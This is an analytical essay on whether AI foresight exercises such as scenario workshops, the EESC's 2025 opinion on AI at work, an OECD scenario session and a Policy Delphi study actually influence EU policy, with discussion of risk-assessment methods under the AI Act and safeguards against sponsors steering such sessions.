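No published results show whether this would work for AI games, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study of the game's influence on players. A good test would randomly assign groups to a version with fast or slow AI progress and collect players' private estimates before and after play. If each group came to think the scenario it had played was more likely, the game would have changed players' beliefs without giving them evidence about how AI will actually develop.

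## Whether these exercises change policy, and for the better

A role-playing game can change what its players believe about AI and leave the law exactly as it was. People who say that a workshop had an impact on policy may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Decision-makers drew on the results | A document or speech that refers to them |
| Influence | They would otherwise have decided differently | A record of what they preferred beforehand, or a comparison with similar officials who never saw the results |
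| Benefit | The changed decision was better | Outcomes compared with those of the alternative, usually over many decisions |

Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would certainly prevent an accident costing £1 billion. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 1%. An official who puts the chance at 3% plans to buy it. If an expert panel then estimates 2%, she may quote its report in a speech, but she still buys the safeguard. The panel changes her decision only if its estimate is below 1% and she drops the plan. Dropping it is the better decision only if the true risk is also below 1%, and a year without an accident would not show that, because even with a 3% risk there is a 97% chance of no accident.

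### From two workshops to a proposed law

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the European Union's institutions, and its members represent employers, workers and other organisations. In January 2025 it adopted an opinion on AI at work after holding two foresight workshops. Its published documents let readers follow ideas from the workshops to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

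The opinion began as a proposal by the committee's Workers' Group. According to the employers' text in the EESC's *Record of the Proceedings* (2025), the original title referred to the "trade union role to prevent and minimise the negative impacts" of AI. The committee later merged the proposal with a request from the Polish government, which was about to chair meetings of EU ministers and had asked about both AI's potential and its risks.

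The workshops followed a method developed by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. The EESC's *Outcome of Foresight workshops* describes it as a structured way for policymakers to prepare for future challenges with stakeholders. Franca Salis-Madinier, the Workers' Group member who drafted the opinion, told the committee that the preparation had involved about 40 experts. Her figure does not show how many of them attended the workshops, or how many represented unions or employers.

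The EESC's *The future of AI in the world of work* (2024) describes four scenarios for 2035 that the first workshop produced in June 2024. They are built around two uncertainties, geopolitical tension and society's acceptance of AI. In "Artificial Intelligence for all", countries agree on minimum standards, and workers help to design and audit AI systems. In "AI for us", rival blocs compete, but European workers trust AI and negotiate a share of the gains. In "AI for the few", distrust and very restrictive EU rules hold back investment, unemployment rises, and employers and workers no longer negotiate. The fourth scenario combines low tension with low acceptance.

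Both scenarios with high acceptance have strong "social dialogue", meaning talks between employers and workers' representatives. None of the four describes a Europe where employers consult nobody but people accept AI anyway because it is cheap and useful. Participants may have had good reasons to think consultation builds trust, but the scenarios are built on that assumption, so they can't be evidence for it.

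At the second workshop, in September 2024, participants described a desirable future. In the EESC's *An ideal vision of AI in the world of work* (2024), people still decide on dismissals, and social dialogue rests on "an effective legislative framework and explicit guidance". In the opinion's key points, listed in *Pro-worker AI*, the EESC similarly calls for human control, training, "explicit guidance" on existing law, and a new EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue.

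This resemblance is only weak evidence that the ideas came from the workshops. The committee's president said the committee had long argued for human control, and a proposal about the role of trade unions would probably have recommended social dialogue anyway. "Explicit guidance" is also a common phrase in Brussels. A recommendation that nobody had made before the workshops would be stronger evidence.

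The key points omit the warning in the "AI for the few" scenario that restrictive rules could damage the European economy. The employers made a similar argument in a counter-opinion against new legislation. Supporters of the opinion could reply that the damage in the scenario comes from rules imposed without consultation, whereas they were asking for more consultation. Still, each group could find support for its position in the same scenarios.

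The two sides still disagreed after the workshops. The EESC reported that the committee adopted the opinion by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. The Employers' Group did not support it, and the counter-opinion lost by 112 votes to 136.

At the same session, Commission Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu announced an initiative on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign tasks, set shifts or assess workers. According to the EESC's *Annex I to the Minutes of the 593rd plenary session* (2025), she was also ready to provide explicit guidance "as recommended in the SOC/803 opinion" (SOC/803 is the opinion's reference number). This is good evidence that the Commission used the opinion, at least.

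The evidence of influence is much weaker. The employers complained that Mînzatu's mission letter, which set out her tasks as commissioner, already called for new legislation on digital technology at work. Other institutions were also pressing for it. In November 2025 the European Parliament's employment committee voted 41 to 6 for a directive on algorithmic management, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*. The following month the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, and the full Parliament adopted its own recommendations. In *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), a reply to a later EESC opinion, the European Commission promised to take the EESC's recommendations into account but did not say which of them had changed its plans.

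As of the end of November 2026, Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* also cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. If the result holds more widely, the opinion's main recommendation was a good one, but that would not show that the workshops were needed to arrive at it.

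### A scenario exercise at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, held a much shorter exercise on 19 April 2023. Its foresight staff assigned each of six speakers to one of three possible futures and asked them about opportunities, dangers and how governments could respond. In one future, companies use AI to catch staff slacking off, and governments use it to enforce traffic rules and decide welfare payments. Vilas Dhar, who runs a charitable foundation, warned that a traffic system designed to maximise revenue from fines could make people doubt that the government cared about road safety.

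The most visible link to later work is a new Expert Group on AI Futures, whose task was to help governments make forward-looking policy. All three of its co-chairs took part in the exercise, so they could have carried ideas from one to the other. But according to the OECD account of the day, the co-chairs were announced in the opening remarks, before anyone had discussed a scenario. The exercise therefore can't have been the reason for creating the group, though the timing could suggest it was, since both date from that spring.

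To show that the exercise had influence, the OECD would need records closer to the EESC's, such as the group's work plans from before and after the exercise and the reasons for each change.

### Who took part in 30 European projects

*Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021), the most detailed review of the topic, covers land use, water, energy and similar subjects rather than AI. It draws on 30 articles, selected from 198 published between 2003 and 2016, that described European projects in enough detail.

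Most participants were professionals representing organisations, and some, such as farmers and forest owners, had a personal stake. Only five projects explicitly reported including citizens, and even these citizens were often leading figures in their communities. A Swiss project on mountain regions chose mainly teachers and pastors to represent the public, and a Portuguese one on a river basin invited the heads of environmental and women's groups.

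All but one of the projects held workshops, and attendance was a common problem. One project invited 70 people to a half-day session and 14 came. Another held three workshops, which drew 57, 9 and 20 participants. Small businesses often couldn't spare the time, because nobody paid them for it. In Slovakia, members of a minority who had mostly left school after the primary years held back in discussions, and one of them said "they won't take our comments seriously anyway".

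Stakeholders were most involved at the start, when they listed trends and chose the most important ones. They less often helped work out what the scenarios meant for policy. Andersen and colleagues note that academic articles may exaggerate this pattern, since researchers tend to write about building scenarios, while companies care more about using them.

The review's 30 projects provide little evidence that stakeholder involvement is crucial for influencing policy, though the review opens by stating that research has shown this. Participants in a European land-use project who controlled the storylines felt strong ownership of them, and many projects reported that people had learned something, but neither is a change in policy. Researchers in another Swiss project had difficulty getting politicians to use the results and concluded that they should have involved the politicians from the beginning.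 That is plausible, but it is one team's hindsight. All 30 projects included stakeholders, so the review can't compare them with projects that didn't.

### Experiments on scenarios and decisions

Experiments can make that kind of comparison, though usually for decisions with no real consequences. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested whether scenario planning makes people less swayed by how a problem is framed. They found that it did, and that it also improved their measure of decision quality. This is evidence that the method can help people reason, but nobody carried out the decisions, so we don't know whether they would have turned out better.

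Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied professionals instead, in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*. The experts judged long-term investments before and after considering them in different scenarios. Using scenarios did not in itself make them more or less confident. Their support for an investment rose if it did well in the scenario and fell if it did badly. They also came to prefer more flexible options.

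Flexibility is often sensible when the future is uncertain, although it usually means giving something up. The other result should worry anyone who relies on a workshop's recommendations, because if support for an investment depends on how it fares in the scenarios, whoever chooses the scenarios can partly choose the recommendation. In the scenarios the EESC's participants saw, strong social dialogue accompanied both futures in which society accepted AI. They might have valued social dialogue less after reading a scenario in which it failed.

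Research on how officials respond to evidence has mostly used the results of past programmes, not forecasts. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, found that policymakers reacted more strongly to good news than to bad news about a programme, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. An official with the same habits would treat a 10% risk much the same whether the experts' range ran from 8% to 12% or from 0.1% to 60%. She might also give too little weight to a panel's estimate if it was worse than she expected.

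Officials can still act on what they learn. In a 2021 study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors, chosen at random, about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. Workshops on AI lack this kind of evidence of influence, but organisers could collect it similarly, for example by sending a panel's report to a random half of the regional governments that might use it. However, reminder letters are cheap and proven, and a forecast about an unprecedented danger would probably persuade fewer mayors.

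### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

Many policy disputes are not about probabilities. Two officials may oppose a rule requiring audits of AI systems, one because she thinks audits are undesirable and the other because he thinks nobody could enforce the rule. Evidence about enforcement might change his mind but not hers. An ordinary Delphi study that asked only whether they supported the rule would record the same answer from both.

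The Policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, separates the reasons people disagree about a policy. Organisers choose people who are likely to disagree and ask them how desirable, feasible, important or probable each policy is. They use the replies to map the disagreements and the assumptions behind them, and do not push the group towards a common answer.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, applied the method to European AI governance. They tested their topics at a meeting in Brussels, then invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry to two rounds of questions in mid-2024. One item stated that the EU would set up new ways for people to take part in governing AI, such as citizen panels. Respondents rated how probable and how desirable this was, each from 1 to 5, and explained their ratings.

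Citizen participation was one of several policies that the experts thought desirable but unlikely. Averaging support and probability would have hidden the gap between the two, which a government can use to identify the obstacle. Arguing for citizen panels would achieve little if most experts already favour them, but money or a legal duty to hold them might help.

The panel also largely agreed that enforcement will matter more than the law's scope or technical details in keeping AI regulation effective as technology changes. This counts against a common view in the EU that laws last longer if they avoid naming particular technologies.

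Only 29 of the 203 people replied, and 12 of them took part in both rounds. In the first round, 12 of 22 respondents (55%) were worried about concentration of power. Two respondents in that round came from industry, and one in the second, so the study can hardly show where companies and their critics disagree. The researchers could also identify who had answered, although the respondents didn't know about each other.

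Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual procedure. They admitted new people to the second round, asked different questions, and passed on only general findings from the first. This exposed a wider range of views but prevented anyone from refining an earlier answer, which makes the study more like two linked surveys. They had expected a Policy Delphi to suit AI better than a search for consensus, but could not test this because they did not run both.

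Another weakness is how long the study took. It appeared in December 2025, a year and a half after the first invitations, and by then the Commission had already proposed loosening some of its digital rules. A map of disagreement is less useful to officials if the policy changes before they receive it.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

European law has created demand for sessions like those described in earlier sections. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", meaning harm on a large scale. A Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Jackson and colleagues report that signatories are expected to do both risk modelling, which describes how a harm could come about, and risk estimation, which judges how likely and severe it would be. They should use "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define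 these, and specialists disagree on what they are. California's SB 53 and the commitments 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul also leave the details of risk assessment largely open.

Suppose three companies assess equally dangerous models. The first asks cybersecurity experts to estimate the yearly loss from one kind of attack. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to work out how capable a model could become before the risk was unacceptable. The third sorts risks into bands from low to high. All three could call their methods state of the art, but a regulator couldn't tell from the results that the models were equally dangerous.

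There is a case for leaving the method open. The Commission's guidance on lawmaking recommends less prescriptive rules, so that laws don't tie everyone to a technical solution that soon becomes outdated. Nuclear safety methods developed gradually. The first large study to estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures appeared in 1975, and engineers in other industries later refined such methods until they became part of regulation. But engineers can list a reactor's parts and the ways they fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system.

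The case against is that companies can choose whichever method produces the most convenient answer, as well as the experts, the scenarios and the level of risk they call acceptable. An estimate made only to satisfy the code might appear in a report without affecting whether the company releases its model. A regulator could test whether estimates affect releases by asking the company to record, before the experts meet, which results would delay one.

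Someone outside the company also has to check the work. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, tiered disclosure and institutions that keep risk models up to date. Tiered disclosure would let a regulator see details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the weakest point in a defence. If the experts in the Policy Delphi are right about enforcement, such checks will matter more than the wording of "state of the art".

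### Misuse and safeguards

A sponsor can influence a session by choosing the question. Participants asked how unions can minimise the harm from AI will list harms and a role for unions, but the same people would produce a different list if asked how AI can make companies more competitive. Sponsors can reply that someone has to choose the question, and that unions and employers are entitled to ask their own. This is fair as long as readers know who asked. The EESC broadened its question to include benefits when it merged it with the Polish request, and outsiders can still see the original title in its records.

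Organisers can have a similar influence without intending it. Andersen and colleagues found that university researchers often ran a project while also acting as experts in it, so they set the task, guided the discussion and edited the results. A separate facilitator would reduce the problem. To avoid hand-picking participants, a European climate project defined the groups it needed and set a minimum number of people for each before looking for individuals. Organisers could also let the sponsor's opponents write some of the questions.

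It is harder to detect a workshop held to justify a decision already made. One sign is that participants may comment on details but can't reject the plan. Andersen and colleagues borrow the term "strawman participation" for such token involvement, and observe that some projects gave stakeholders nearly finished scenarios, often because time and money were short. The order of events is another clue, as with the mission letter and the OECD's expert group, but it does not prove bad faith. After the AI Act became law, the Commission held workshops on how to implement it, and these can improve how officials apply it. The organisers only need to say that the law itself is not up for discussion.

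If the decision is really open, the decision-maker can write down her preferred option and what would change her mind, then leave the note with someone independent until the session ends. Afterwards she can publish a reply to each recommendation, including those she rejects. Dissent also needs protection. The EESC's rules require it to attach a defeated counter-opinion to the final text if the counter-opinion wins more than a quarter of the votes, so Mînzatu could read the employers' objections alongside the recommendations.

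A probability can mislead even when everyone involved is honest. "A 62% chance of major harm from AI" sounds like a forecast of catastrophe, but the monthly panel's question counted any event by 2050 that killed 50 people. A number is clearer to a busy minister than "a serious risk" only if the minister knows what event it refers to. Organisers could help by publishing a sentence that others can copy whole, with the event, the deadline, the assumptions and the type of average. For the highest figure in the MIT study, it might read: "On average, 120 specialists gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by September 2030, if nobody added new safeguards."
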